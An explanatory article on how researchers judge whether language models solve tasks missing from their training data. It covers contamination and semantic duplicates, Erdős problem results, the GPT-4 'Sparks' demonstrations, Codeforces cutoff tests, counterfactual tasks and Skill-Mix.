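# Language model successes on tasks that may be absent from their training data: the cases and the disputes over them

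## What it means for a task to be absent from training data

A language model is a computer program that generates text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. It learns to do this from its training data, an enormous collection of writing, much of it from the public internet. When a model answers a question correctly, it may have worked the answer out, or it may have reproduced that answer, or something close to it, from its training data.

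Researchers look for tasks that the training data could not have covered. They have asked models to use a grammar book to translate a language that barely appears on the web, to solve olympiad problems written after training ended, and to work on open conjectures. Supporters cite the successes as proof that language models can do more than their training data covered. Critics reply that the technique was familiar, that the material had leaked into the training data, or that the software around the model produced the result. Much of the disagreement is about what "absent" should mean, which depends on how training works.

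### How training works

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides the making of a model into stages. In pretraining, developers run billions or trillions of examples through a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge number of connection strengths called weights. Whenever the network predicts badly, an algorithm adjusts the weights a little, and this goes on for weeks or months. The finished model may recite a passage from the training text, particularly one that appeared many times, but the weights hold no searchable copy of that text, so nobody can look up in them whether a given problem was included.

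After pretraining, developers train the model further for particular uses. For mathematics and programming, the important method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The developer sets problems whose answers a program can check, and the training algorithm reinforces whatever led to correct answers. This training helps produce reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. The practice problems are also training data, so a test problem can enter the training data at this stage as well as during pretraining.

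The training cutoff is the date after which no text entered a model's training data. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the documentation page for the model of that name, lists a release date of 1 September 2026 and a training data cutoff of June 2026. A problem that someone first wrote down in August 2026 therefore cannot be in that model's weights. The page also lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive. Only the training data cutoff matters for a claim of novelty, because the training data may include some text from after the reliable knowledge cutoff. A newer model does not always have newer data, and Anthropic also lists a training data cutoff of June 2026 for the later Fable 5.2.

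A model can also work with material that was absent from its training data if the user puts that material in the prompt. Learning a task this way, with no change to the model's weights, is called in-context learning. Claude Fable 5.1 accepts roughly 555,000 words at once, so a prompt can include several textbooks.

In most of the recent successes in mathematics, the model runs inside a harness, also called scaffolding, which is code that prompts the model repeatedly, gives it tools, and checks or combines its outputs. The harness often includes a verifier, which is a program, proof checker or second model that accepts or rejects what the model proposes. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent that generates, verifies and revises proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. Other systems have the model write proofs in Lean, a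 formal language that lets a computer check every step.

### Degrees of contact

There are several cases between a problem that appears word for word in the training data and one that is wholly unlike anything in the data. An invented problem can illustrate the range. A gardener has a row of 20 plots, numbered 1 to 20, and plants roses in 11 of them. The task is to show that two of the planted plots have numbers with no common divisor except 1.

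The solution is to group the plots into ten neighbouring pairs, 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on up to 19 and 20. With eleven roses, at least two must share a pair. Neighbouring numbers have no common divisor above 1, because any common divisor must also divide their difference, which is 1. The table below varies the training data for this same problem.

| Degree of contact | What the training data hold | What the model still has to supply |
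|---|---|---|
| Same item | The rose problem, with its solution | Recall |
| Near-duplicate | A proof, using 50 pairs, that any 51 numbers from 1 to 100 include two with no common divisor except 1 | New numbers and new wording |
| Known technique that solves it directly | Pairing arguments about other things, for example that 11 people in a row of 20 seats must include two neighbours | The decision to pair up the plots, and a routine fact about divisors |
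| Known techniques in a new combination | Counting arguments about socks and drawers in one place, facts about divisors in another, never the two together | The connection |
| New idea | No counting argument of this kind anywhere | The principle that with more objects than boxes, some box holds two |

The rose problem is a reworded version of an old number theory exercise, which any large collection of mathematical text is likely to include. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) calls such near-duplicates "semantic duplicates". A training example is a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the example is enough to solve the item. This includes a training example that is a more general problem with the same solution.

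Spiesberger and colleagues searched part of the published training data of the model Olmo 3 and found at least one such duplicate for 76% of the test problems in CodeForces, a set of programming-contest tasks. Developers filter test items out of their data, but the filters mostly look for shared strings of words. None of the standard filters that the researchers tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates they had found. A developer's statement that it removed the test questions therefore gives little assurance that it also removed their duplicates.

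Research problems have near-duplicates as well. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that catalogues more than a thousand questions left by Paul Erdős. In December 2025, Aletheia correctly solved number 397, which the site listed as open at the time. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* that the problem later turned out to be a variant of one from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. They had checked the model's written reasoning and concluded that it had not taken the solution directly from the literature, but they could not rule out that the model had absorbed the solution during pretraining, a danger they call "subconscious plagiarism".

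The categories higher up the table are harder to tell apart, and no mechanical test separates them. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) rejects absence from Mathlib, the main library of Lean proofs, as a test of whether a theorem is new, because trivial theorems would pass, and so would results that mathematicians have published but nobody has formalised. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) surveys 38 groups of AI-written proofs that OpenAI released in October 2026, and grades each device in a proof as new, a new combination, incremental or unclear. A device graded "new" may still consist entirely of classical parts, and the grades are provisional because they rest on AI readings of the proofs and on literature searches of uneven depth.

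*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) describes a more suggestive measure, "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts", which is the length of the shortest hint from which experts could rebuild the proof. For the roses, "pair up neighbours" would be enough. The paper acknowledges that a short hint can still be very surprising, for instance when it comes from a distant area of mathematics. The measure also depends on what experts already know, since "pair up neighbours" might not help someone who had never seen a counting argument.

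### Three replies to a claimed success

The reply that the technique was familiar has a weak and a strong form. The weak form concerns one solution at a time, and a critic has to name the earlier technique and show that it takes only a few steps to get from there to the solution. Sometimes the people behind the result do this themselves. Kevin Barreto, who helped solve Erdős problems 205, 401, 728 and 729 with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, stresses in the paper by Feng and colleagues that the arguments closely follow earlier human ones. In January 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao described the fully autonomous solutions to date as short and largely standard. That description was soon out of date, because later that year models settled problems that had been famous in their fields for decades.

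Even where the weak form succeeds, it may prove less than the critic wants. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, point out that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas, and that a famously difficult problem may be solved by a small change to known methods that everyone had missed. This is also true of human solutions. A critic who shows that a model combined known techniques has ruled out a new idea, but has not shown that a working mathematician would think less of the solution.

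In its strong form, the claim is that language models can only recombine what they have learned, and so will never produce a new kind of concept. Gangloff (2026) argues for a version of this in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*. The leading example is Alan Turing, who in 1936 turned the practice of a clerk following a rulebook into a mathematical object. Gangloff argues that no search over objects of an already given kind, however long, would have produced that step. The conclusion depends on the premise that current models are recombination engines, which Gangloff infers from the pattern of results so far and calls an open, empirical matter. Listing solutions that recombine known techniques cannot establish the strong form, however long the list. That would require an explanation of why the model could do nothing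 else, and one clear counterexample would refute the claim.

A critic who says that the material leaked must show that the test item, its answer or a near copy of either was in the training data, which is what contamination usually means. For most leading models the critic cannot show this directly because developers disclose little about their training data, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. The critic can often show that the material was public before the training cutoff. A defender can only report that searches found nothing, and counts of apparently new solutions tend to fall on closer checking. Feng and colleagues at one point counted nine new autonomous solutions among Aletheia's answers, but were left with five after looking more closely at the literature and the intended meaning of the problems.

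The remaining reply is that the harness deserves the credit. The right evidence for this is an ablation, a rerun with one component removed or replaced. If a much weaker model does equally well in the same harness, or the same model fails without it, the result supports the critic. Results can also count against the critic. Adamczewski and Bloom report that in an earlier test on open conjectures, a richer harness with subagents and persistent memory did no better than a basic one, and access to an offline library of mathematics papers didn't help either.

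The harness around a model also contributes to its results. Aletheia's verifier cut 700 Erdős problems to 212 candidate answers, and human graders then found only 13 that were correct and addressed the question Erdős had meant to ask. Without that filtering, a reader would have faced hundreds of wrong answers. But filtering selects proofs and does not write them, so the harness's role is a much stronger objection to the claim that a model is reliable than to the claim that it found a particular argument.

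The replies are compatible, and a single success can draw all of them, as Problem 397 did. The counterexample was simple, an earlier version of the problem had been public for more than a decade, and a generate-and-verify harness had produced the answer.

### What announcements leave out

These replies are hard to assess without knowing how a result was produced. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, an essay based on a lecture at that year's International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao (2026) observes that most of the public evidence does not come from controlled conditions. Companies and users announce successes and not failures. They often don't disclose how many attempts were made, how much computing power was used, how much "human scaffolding" (help from people rather than software) was involved, or how far the problem overlaps with earlier literature.

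Announced successes are especially hard to interpret when failures go unreported. If a system solves one problem in a hundred, five hundred attempts will produce five successes, and an outsider who sees only those five can't tell it from a system that solved five out of five.

Adamczewski and Bloom, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, add a fifth shortcoming, that nobody systematically tries different models on the same problems, so it is unclear when models first became able to solve them or which models can. In their benchmark, they tested five models on 68 open Erdős problems, and the best model settled two. They fixed the problems and the budget in advance, allowed no human help and counted every failure. These rules address every shortcoming on the list except overlap with the literature.

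They argue that this overlap is a spectrum. At one end, the literature already contains the solution and the model reproduces it. Towards the other end, the solution applies or recombines known results in ways that can amount to legitimate research. An open problem has no complete solution to reproduce, which rules out the first extreme, but a model's solution could still fall anywhere else on the spectrum. Tao's phrase "degree of contamination" covers the whole range. "Contamination" is more useful in its narrow sense of a copy or near copy, because the wide sense would make most published mathematics contaminated.

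### Ways of arguing that a task is new

Since outsiders can rarely inspect the training data of a leading model, most claims of novelty rest on indirect arguments. The simplest is that the task is not on the web, because the tester has just made it up or because it involves a language in which hardly anyone has published. This depends on how well the tester searched, and a made-up task may still be a near-duplicate of an existing one, as in the roses example. A firmer argument is that the task postdates the training cutoff, as with each year's olympiad problems. The date rules out the exact problem, but new problems resemble old ones because the people who set them draw on a common stock of techniques. Testers can also keep questions secret, which protects them as long as everyone who handles them is careful and honest.

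Mathematicians can test a model on problems whose proofs they have withheld. For *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), they contributed problems that they had solved in their own work without publishing the solutions. Testers can also choose a problem that nobody has solved, but some problems labeled "open" already have published solutions. This was true of eight of the 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia answered correctly and as intended. An open problem also loses its value as a test once someone solves it, because the proof may enter the training data of later models.

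The most direct approach is to use a model whose training data is known. Researchers can train a model on a known collection of text, or take one with published data and search that data for the test items. They can then observe contamination instead of inferring it, or introduce it on purpose and measure the effect. However, this approach limits them to smaller models. The version of Olmo 3 that Spiesberger and colleagues used for their main experiments has about 7 billion weights, which is small by current standards, and the celebrated results came from other models.

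## Hand-picked demonstrations with early GPT-4

In September 2022, six months before OpenAI released GPT-4, researchers at Microsoft got access to an early version of the model and spent the next months setting it unusual tasks. In March 2023 fourteen of them, led by Sébastien Bubeck, published a 155-page paper called *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. They argued that GPT-4 was a step towards artificial general intelligence, a machine that can do anything the human brain can do. Their argument depended heavily on the claim that GPT-4 could not have memorised its answers.

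Bubeck explained the method that month on Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023). Researchers normally measure a model with a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. But the Microsoft group did not know what was in GPT-4's training data, which might have included any public benchmark. Google had hidden a code in its BIG-bench test collection so that people could tell whether a model had trained on the files, and GPT-4 could reproduce the code. The group therefore made up tasks that it believed nobody had put online.

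### The examples

Bubeck first tested GPT-4 on tasks such as mathematical puzzles and poetry analysis, but he always suspected that the answer was somewhere on the internet. Then he asked it to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams in mathematical documents. The model wrote code that produced a crude pink unicorn, with an oval body, rectangles for legs, small squares for hooves and a yellow triangle for a horn. Bubeck was "pretty sure" that no such drawing existed online, mainly because the idea was so odd: "who would draw a unicorn in a mathematical language?"

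His colleague Ece Kamar at first assumed that GPT-4 had memorised a pink unicorn from somewhere. Kamar describes the test that followed in *Greetings, People Of Earth*, a 2023 episode of the radio programme This American Life. The researchers deleted the horn from the code, turned the animal to face the other way, and gave the result to a new session of GPT-4, which had no record of the first. They asked it to add the missing horn, and it put the horn on the head.

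The edit is better evidence than the original drawing. If GPT-4 had copied the horn from a memorised picture, the horn would have landed in its old position, so GPT-4 must have used the altered code to find the head. But the edit doesn't show that GPT-4 composed the first picture unaided. In an essay on the paper, Roland also argues that correcting drawing code is not different in kind from correcting a badly formed sentence, which language models were already known to do well.

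Another task was to explain how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail stably. The researchers chose this unusual set of objects so that no web page would contain the answer. The answer from ChatGPT, the older model, was to balance the nail on the bottle and put the eggs on top of the nail. GPT-4's answer was to lay the book flat, arrange the eggs on it in a three-by-three square, and place the laptop on the eggs, then the bottle, then the nail, point upwards.

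ChatGPT had presumably also trained on plenty of text about books and eggs, so the contrast suggests that familiarity with the objects was not enough. It doesn't show whether GPT-4 succeeded through better reasoning or more relevant training text. Much of the answer also follows from the familiar rule of putting broad, flat things at the bottom and small things at the top, though arranging the eggs in a square required more than that rule.

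GPT-4 also wrote a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers. According to a *New York Times* report carried by Deccan Herald in May 2023, this was among the first things that Bubeck's group tried, and it left him wondering "What is going on?" In the standard proof, which is more than two thousand years old, one multiplies the primes on any finite list and adds 1. The result has a prime factor that is missing from the list. GPT-4's training data surely contained that argument many times. The request for verse combined familiar things in a new way, and that combination was the idea of the person who wrote the prompt.

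For the mathematics section, the researchers adapted a problem from the 2022 International Mathematical Olympiad, which took place after GPT-4's training cutoff of September 2021. In the adapted version, g is a function on the positive numbers such that for every x there is exactly one y with g(x) + g(y) ≤ 2xy. A key step is to show that if g(x) > x², then g(y) < y². Otherwise g(x) + g(y) would be greater than x² + y², which is at least 2xy, contradicting the choice of y.

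GPT-4 stated this conclusion but left out the comparison with x² + y² that justifies it, and elsewhere it used one letter for two different quantities. The paper called the proof correct. A sympathetic reader can fill the gap, but cannot then be sure that the model had the full argument rather than just an outline. The problem also differed only slightly from the olympiad's original. The original condition is x·f(y) + y·f(x) ≤ 2, and defining g(x) as x·f(1/x) turns it into the new one. Someone who knew a solution to the original would have little left to do, so the case for novelty depends much more on the olympiad's date than on the changes.

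Some of the examples were not meant to be new. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, asked GPT-4 about two men and a cat that one of them moves while the other is out. GPT-4 correctly answered that the absent man would expect the cat to be where he had left it. This American Life calls this a famous type of question, and it remains the same type when the animal is changed.

### Objections to the paper

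The day after the paper came out, the scientist and author Gary Marcus objected that OpenAI had revealed nothing about GPT-4's architecture or training data. Outside scientists therefore could not test the paper's central claim. Marcus also passed on a warning from Ernest Davis that OpenAI had begun adding users' experiments to its training data. If so, a researcher could spoil a new question by typing it in, because a later version of the model might train on it.

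Outsiders also could not repeat the experiments, because the Microsoft group had used an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet trained to avoid hate speech, misinformation and other unwanted content. According to Deccan Herald, Microsoft said the public version was less powerful. Anyone who tried the same prompts on the public model and got worse answers could not tell whether the paper's claims were exaggerated or the model had changed.

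The claim about unicorns is easier to check, and it was too strong. According to Roland, the AI researcher Margaret Mitchell said that the internet has plenty of examples of fantasy animals drawn in TikZ. *The TikZducks package* (2019), a manual by the developer samcarter for drawing rubber ducks in TikZ, gives the code for a "unicorn duck" with a pink body, a horn and long hair. A companion manual, *The TikZlings package* (2019), covers fourteen animals, none of them a unicorn. Both manuals date from April 2019, more than two years before GPT-4's training cutoff.

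The duck is not a near-duplicate of GPT-4's unicorn, because the code in the manual calls up a ready-made duck and switches on the horn by name, whereas GPT-4 assembled a four-legged animal from separate shapes. But the package's source code builds its ducks mostly from basic geometric shapes, so training on it would have given a model an example of how to put a cartoon animal together in TikZ. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether GPT-4 was trained on that code. Bubeck's main reason for thinking the drawing was new was that nobody would draw such a thing in TikZ, but hobbyists had been doing something very similar for years. Neither Marcus nor Roland names an earlier version of the stacking puzzle.

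The authors also chose which results to print. This need not be dishonest, since people naturally remember and share the answers that surprised them. Striking anecdotes came from other sources besides *Sparks* at the time, and more systematic testing gave less impressive results. *Mathematical Capabilities of ChatGPT* found that GPT-4 could handle undergraduate mathematics but failed at graduate level. The paper contrasts this with the many positive media reports about the models' exam results, which it calls "a potential case of selection bias".

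In their introduction, Bubeck and his colleagues describe their approach as subjective and informal, and say that it may not meet the standards of rigorous scientific evaluation. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University took that admission as evidence that a company was using the format of a research paper for publicity. Bubeck and his colleagues replied that formal benchmarks no longer worked, because GPT-4 might have trained on them, in which case they could not separate reasoning from recall. Bubeck also thought that the existing benchmarks were too easy for GPT-4.

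They reported failures too. GPT-4 made elementary arithmetic mistakes and placed a McDonald's at the wrong gate of Seattle's airport. On the podcast, Bubeck described giving it a short sum and asking which single digit to change so that the result would change in a given way. A person would try several digits, but GPT-4 named one more or less at random and then gave a justification for it. Bubeck also said that GPT-4 could not prove theorems that humans did not know how to prove, and that doing so would leave no room for ambiguity. Language models have since proved many such theorems.

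### The Codeforces test

In the same month as the *Sparks* paper, a much simpler experiment produced contrary evidence. The programmer Horace He gave GPT-4 problems from the easy category of the contest website Codeforces, where every problem has a known date. GPT-4 solved all ten that dated from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discussed the result in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* and looked for the date after which GPT-4 could no longer solve the problems. It regularly solved easy problems from before 5 September 2021 but none from after 12 September, and its training cutoff was that same month. They also found direct evidence of memorisation. When given only a problem's title, GPT-4 produced a link to the contest in which the problem had appeared, with the round number off by one. The model had no internet access, so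 the link must have come from its training.

A drop like this at the training cutoff is stronger evidence than any single answer, because a correct solution to one old problem could come from either recall or reasoning. The model, the website and the difficulty category are the same before and after the cutoff, but solutions to the later problems are very unlikely to have been in the training data. If GPT-4 had been working the problems out, it should have done about equally well on both sets.

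Chance or a difference in difficulty could also produce such a gap. If the date made no difference and the two groups were equally hard, the probability that all ten successes would fall among the old problems is 1 in 184,756. But problems labelled easy may have become harder over the years, which could explain a gap between problems from before 2021 and problems from 2023. It is a poor explanation for a change within one week of September 2021, though chance is harder to rule out there because Narayanan and Kapoor give no counts for that part of the test.

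Larger studies supported the original finding. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 did much worse on Codeforces problems released after September 2021, at every level of difficulty. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) covered Codeforces and Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. The GPT models' pass rates varied with a problem's release date and with its popularity on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. Memorisation would explain both trends, because a popular problem has more copies of its solution online. Popular problems may also be easier, so the GitHub trend alone would be less convincing.

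The ten failures show that GPT-4 could appear competent on old programming problems and still fail new ones of the same kind. An impressive answer to a possibly familiar question is therefore very weak evidence of reasoning. The failures do not show that GPT-4 could not solve any new problem, since a model that could solve one in four would still fail ten in a row about 6% of the time. They also do not show that it had memorised the unicorn or the stacking answer.

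The Microsoft group recognised that GPT-4 might have seen programming problems during training. Besides the mock job interviews that GPT-4 had passed, they assembled 100 problems that were posted on LeetCode, a site for practising interview questions, after 8 October 2022, which was after GPT-4's pretraining. But a posting date is weaker evidence that a problem is new on LeetCode than on Codeforces, because interview questions circulate for years and can be posted long after they were first used.

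These failures can't be carried over to current models. In 2025 an OpenAI reasoning model reached gold-medal standard on that year's olympiad problems, which were newer than its training data. One of its developers told Scientific American that a year and a half earlier the team had often still been thinking about grade-school mathematics. Models have since solved research problems that had no known solution to memorise. The comparison He made can still be run on any model with a known training cutoff.

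### What a single success can establish

A single demonstration can show that an ability exists, provided that somebody has checked the output. When GPT-4 produced a unicorn for Bubeck, it showed that a language model could write code to draw a recognisable animal, whatever its training data contained.

A hand-picked demonstration cannot show how often the model succeeds. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same request can produce a good drawing once and a poor one the next time. Roland complains that the unicorn example came with no measurements and no similar prompts for comparison.

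Similar prompts would also help to show whether a developer had trained a model for one particular drawing. The programmer Simon Willison tests new models by asking for a picture, in code, of a pelican riding a bicycle. The test is now well known, so a developer could train a model to pass it. Willison said in November 2025 that if a model ever drew an excellent pelican, he would ask for other creatures on other vehicles, and much worse results would show that the developer had trained it for the test. The unicorn prompt now needs to be varied in the same way, because Prompt Engineering Guide's *Drawing TiKZ Diagram* lists "Draw a unicorn in TiKZ" as a standard test prompt. A current model that draws a fine unicorn may well have been trained on examples of the task.

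Even good results on every variant would not show where the ability came from. A model trained on thousands of TikZ animals might draw a new one well by adapting those examples, but a model that had seen very few could produce a drawing that looked the same by working out the rest from written descriptions. Telling these cases apart would require searching GPT-4's training data, which OpenAI has not published.

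## Altered tasks and counting arguments

Researchers who cannot search a model's training data can still test the model by changing one rule of a task that the data surely covered. They choose the change so that a memorised answer is wrong but finding the right one takes the same skill. A model that has the skill should do about as well as before, and one that relies on remembered cases should do worse. Researchers call the altered versions counterfactual tasks.

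Addition is a simple example. In base ten, 46 + 35 is 81. Base nine has no digit 9, and the second column counts nines instead of tens. Adding 6 and 5 gives eleven, which is one nine plus two, so the last digit is 2 and the carry is 1. Then 4 + 3 + 1 is 8, and the answer is 82. The procedure is the same in both bases, but anyone who recites the base-ten answer from memory will say 81.

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to eleven tasks. GPT-4 got every two-digit sum right in base ten but 23% in base nine. When told to think step by step, it got 98% right in base ten and 39% in base nine. Other tasks involved chess with the knights and bishops swapped, drawings turned upside down, and a version of Python that numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0. GPT-4 correctly predicted the output of 74% of short programs in normal Python and 25% in the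 altered version.

To check whether GPT-4's low scores came from misunderstanding the altered rule, Wu and colleagues asked it which number comes next in base nine, and it was right 90% of the time. They concede that base nine may also be harder, because its sums have more digits on average. But difficulty does not explain the pattern across bases well. Without step-by-step prompting, GPT-4 scored 82% in base eight and 63% in base sixteen, both common in computing, but only 38% in base eleven, which is much closer to base ten than base sixteen is.

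When GPT-4 worked step by step, adding sixteen worked examples to the prompt raised its score on base-nine arithmetic from 39% to 88%. Wu and colleagues concluded that a model can both reason and recite.

### Common and rare ciphers

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a hundred sentences in each of the 25 possible shifts and told it which shift they had used. It decoded 82% of the sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2.

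When decoding shift ciphers, GPT-4 scored at least 50% on shifts of 1, 3 and 13, and below 3% on all the others. Frequency can explain this result, since those three shifts are the most common in a large sample of web text. Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and internet forums use 13 to hide spoilers. Difficulty cannot explain it, because counting back two letters is no harder than counting back three.

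The errors also fit this explanation. Given "Well, if they don't come, so be it" with a shift of 2, GPT-4 answered "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it". McCoy and colleagues argue that a model trained to predict text tends to produce probable words when the answer is uncertain. Even with a shift of 13, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 51% on ordinary sentences to 13% on jumbled ones.

They do not claim that language models cannot do the rare tasks. They used simple prompts to compare common and rare versions under the same conditions, and they expected better prompting to raise the scores.

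### The dispute over letter strings

Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu of the University of California, Los Angeles, had meanwhile reached the more favourable conclusion that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged in GPT-3, GPT-4's predecessor, without direct training. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), they tested GPT-3 on analogy problems they had made up themselves. On most types of letter-string problem, it did better than the average of 57 undergraduates.

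A letter-string problem shows one string changing into another and asks for the same change to a new string. The table gives one problem in the normal alphabet and two in a permuted alphabet. Only two stretches of the permuted alphabet matter here: k w b f z t and, later in the alphabet, q a h v g m.

| Alphabet and step | Example | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, one step | a b c d → a b c e | i j k l → ? | i j k m |
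| Permuted, one step | q a h v → q a h g | k w b f → ? | k w b z |
| Permuted, two steps | q a h v → q a h m | k w b f → ? | k w b t |

In the normal alphabet, the last letter moves forward one place, from d to e, so l becomes m. In the permuted alphabet, g comes after v, and z comes after f. A solver who reverted to the normal alphabet would turn f into g. In the two-step version, v skips g to reach m, so f must skip z to reach t.

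Damian Hodel and Jevin West introduced the permuted alphabet and the two-step problems in *Response* (2023) to find out whether GPT-3 was reasoning or reciting its training data. The scores of GPT-3 and GPT-4 dropped. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then ran a larger study, described in full in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), using 28 permuted alphabets, with between two and 20 letters out of place, and several alphabets made of symbols. On the simplest problems, people averaged 75%, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. People did about equally well whatever the alphabet, while the models did much worse on the altered ones. This contrast was weaker on harder problems, such as those that also reversed the order of the letters, because people did badly on them too.

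Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied to Hodel and West and to Lewis and Mitchell's first report. They argued that a permuted alphabet tests counting as well as analogy, because the solver must work out each letter's position in an unfamiliar list, and language models are known to count badly. So they tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. It used code to look up the letters' positions without being told to. It solved 40 of 60 one-step problems and 30 of 60 two-step problems, about as well as people did. It did equally well with a second permuted alphabet that they had just created, so leaked problems cannot explain its success.

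Some of the errors support the counting explanation. GPT-4 got nine out of ten two-step problems of one type wrong, and it had not used code to measure the step in any of those nine. But the two versions of GPT-4 differed in more than access to code. Webb and colleagues told the version without code to give only its answer, whereas the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning at length, so either the code or the written reasoning could have raised the score. Difficulty with counting also explains failures on two-step problems better than failures on one-step problems, where the solver only has to find a letter in the list and read off the next one. Lewis and Mitchell had checked that the models could usually do this.

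Lewis and Mitchell's full paper, which appeared after the reply, added a test that does not involve letter positions. Webb and colleagues had invented the "digit matrix", a grid of numbers with a gap at the bottom right, and had cited it as a completely new task. When Lewis and Mitchell put the gap elsewhere, GPT-4's score fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose slightly. GPT-4 could identify the gap's location in all nine positions, so the counting reply does not explain this failure. But replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference to GPT-4's score, which is evidence against the idea that it had merely memorised patterns of numbers.

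### The counting argument of Skill-Mix

Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-Mix*, tried to guarantee novelty by combining so many requirements that the training data could not contain most of the combinations. They listed 101 language skills, such as using a metaphor, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing. The test picks k skills and one topic at random, and the model must write a passage on that topic that displays all the skills in at most k − 1 sentences.

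One request was for a passage about duelling that used metaphor, self-serving bias, everyday physics and statistical syllogism (an inference from what is true of most members of a group). In GPT-4's passage, a duellist called the fight a "dance with steel" and said victory was as certain as an object's fall. The duellist also claimed to be nimble, like most renowned duellists, and said that only uneven ground could cause a loss.

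The number of possible requests is the number of ways to choose k skills from N, multiplied by the number of topics, T. For five of the 101 skills and one of the 100 topics, that is 79,208,745 × 100, or about 7.9 billion. This count alone does not prove that most requests are new, because the researchers allow for up to 50 billion sentences in RedPajama, a public collection of text that they used as a stand-in for GPT-4's training data.

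The argument therefore also depends on how rare the skills are. After removing the 17 most common ones, the researchers estimated that a skill appears on average in at most 1.44% of passages, and a topic in at most 0.22%. If skills and topics occur independently, the expected number of passages with five given skills and a given topic is at most

0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × 50,000,000,000 ≈ 0.07.

At most about 7% of the five-skill requests would then have a matching passage in the collection. GPT-4 earned full marks on 12% of the five-skill requests under the strictest grading. Even if it succeeded on every request with a match, about two-fifths of its successes would be new combinations. For six skills, the expected number of matching passages falls to 0.001, while GPT-4 scored 8%, so nearly all of those successes would be new.

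The five-skill result is fragile. The researchers checked independence only for pairs of skills, and rhetorical devices probably cluster in speeches and textbooks. If five-skill passages were twice as common as the formula implies, the collection could cover 14% of the requests, more than GPT-4 got right. The six-skill result could hold even if the formula were off by a factor of fifty, but it rests on very few passages. The researchers started with 100 six-skill requests, and removing those with common skills would leave about 32, so 8% is only two or three successes. GPT-4 also graded its own work, and the researchers spot-checked the grades.

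Even if the calculation holds, it shows only that the text is new. Every skill on the list has a Wikipedia entry, and the prompt included a definition and an example of each. In the terms of the roses example, this is a new combination of known techniques. Still, a model can know the separate skills and fail to combine them. Under the same strict grading, the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's LLaMA-2 got full marks on 22% of two-skill requests and on none of the three-skill requests.

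Models may learn to combine skills from their training, since ordinary prose often uses several at once. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) reports that two small models trained on examples of combined skills scored above 15% on five-skill requests drawn from the practised skills, but only about 6% when the requests drew from the full set of skills. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) describes a more controlled test. The researchers trained a small model on two forms of argument that it handled badly, and never put both in the same training example. The model could then use both in one passage with high accuracy. This is good evidence that a model can combine skills it has learned separately, although this model had practised combining each of them with other skills.

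### How much of the drop remains

Reasoning models have removed much of the gap between familiar and altered tasks. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of their tests on an early version of OpenAI's o1. GPT-4 had scored 76% at forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 3% at forming them from the second letters, while o1 scored 100% and 99.9%. But a gap returned on harder items. For example, when all the words in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting them in alphabetical order than in reverse.

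The strongest models now have little trouble with the letter-string problems. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) tested five recent models on 1,200 problems in a permuted alphabet. GPT-5.4 solved 99% of the one-step problems and 97% of the two-step problems, where people in the study by Webb and colleagues had averaged 51.5%. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 solved 59% and 29.5%. Long and colleagues did not test the normal alphabet, so they could not directly measure how much permuting it lowered scores, but GPT-5.4's scores could have dropped by at most three points. However, the benchmark had been public for more than two years, so the altered problems may have entered the training data.

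Language models still make mistakes on altered versions of famous puzzles. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested eleven leading models on 25 well-known logic puzzles and 149 altered versions. The models solved the originals almost perfectly but did worse than people on the altered ones, often because they repeated the remembered solution. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), even reasoning models answered altered puzzles with the original solution about a fifth of the time. All the models did better when the researchers moved the altered puzzles to a different setting, so the logic was not the main obstacle. Such a failure is evidence that the model remembers the original puzzle, but not that it would fail on a puzzle unlike any famous one.

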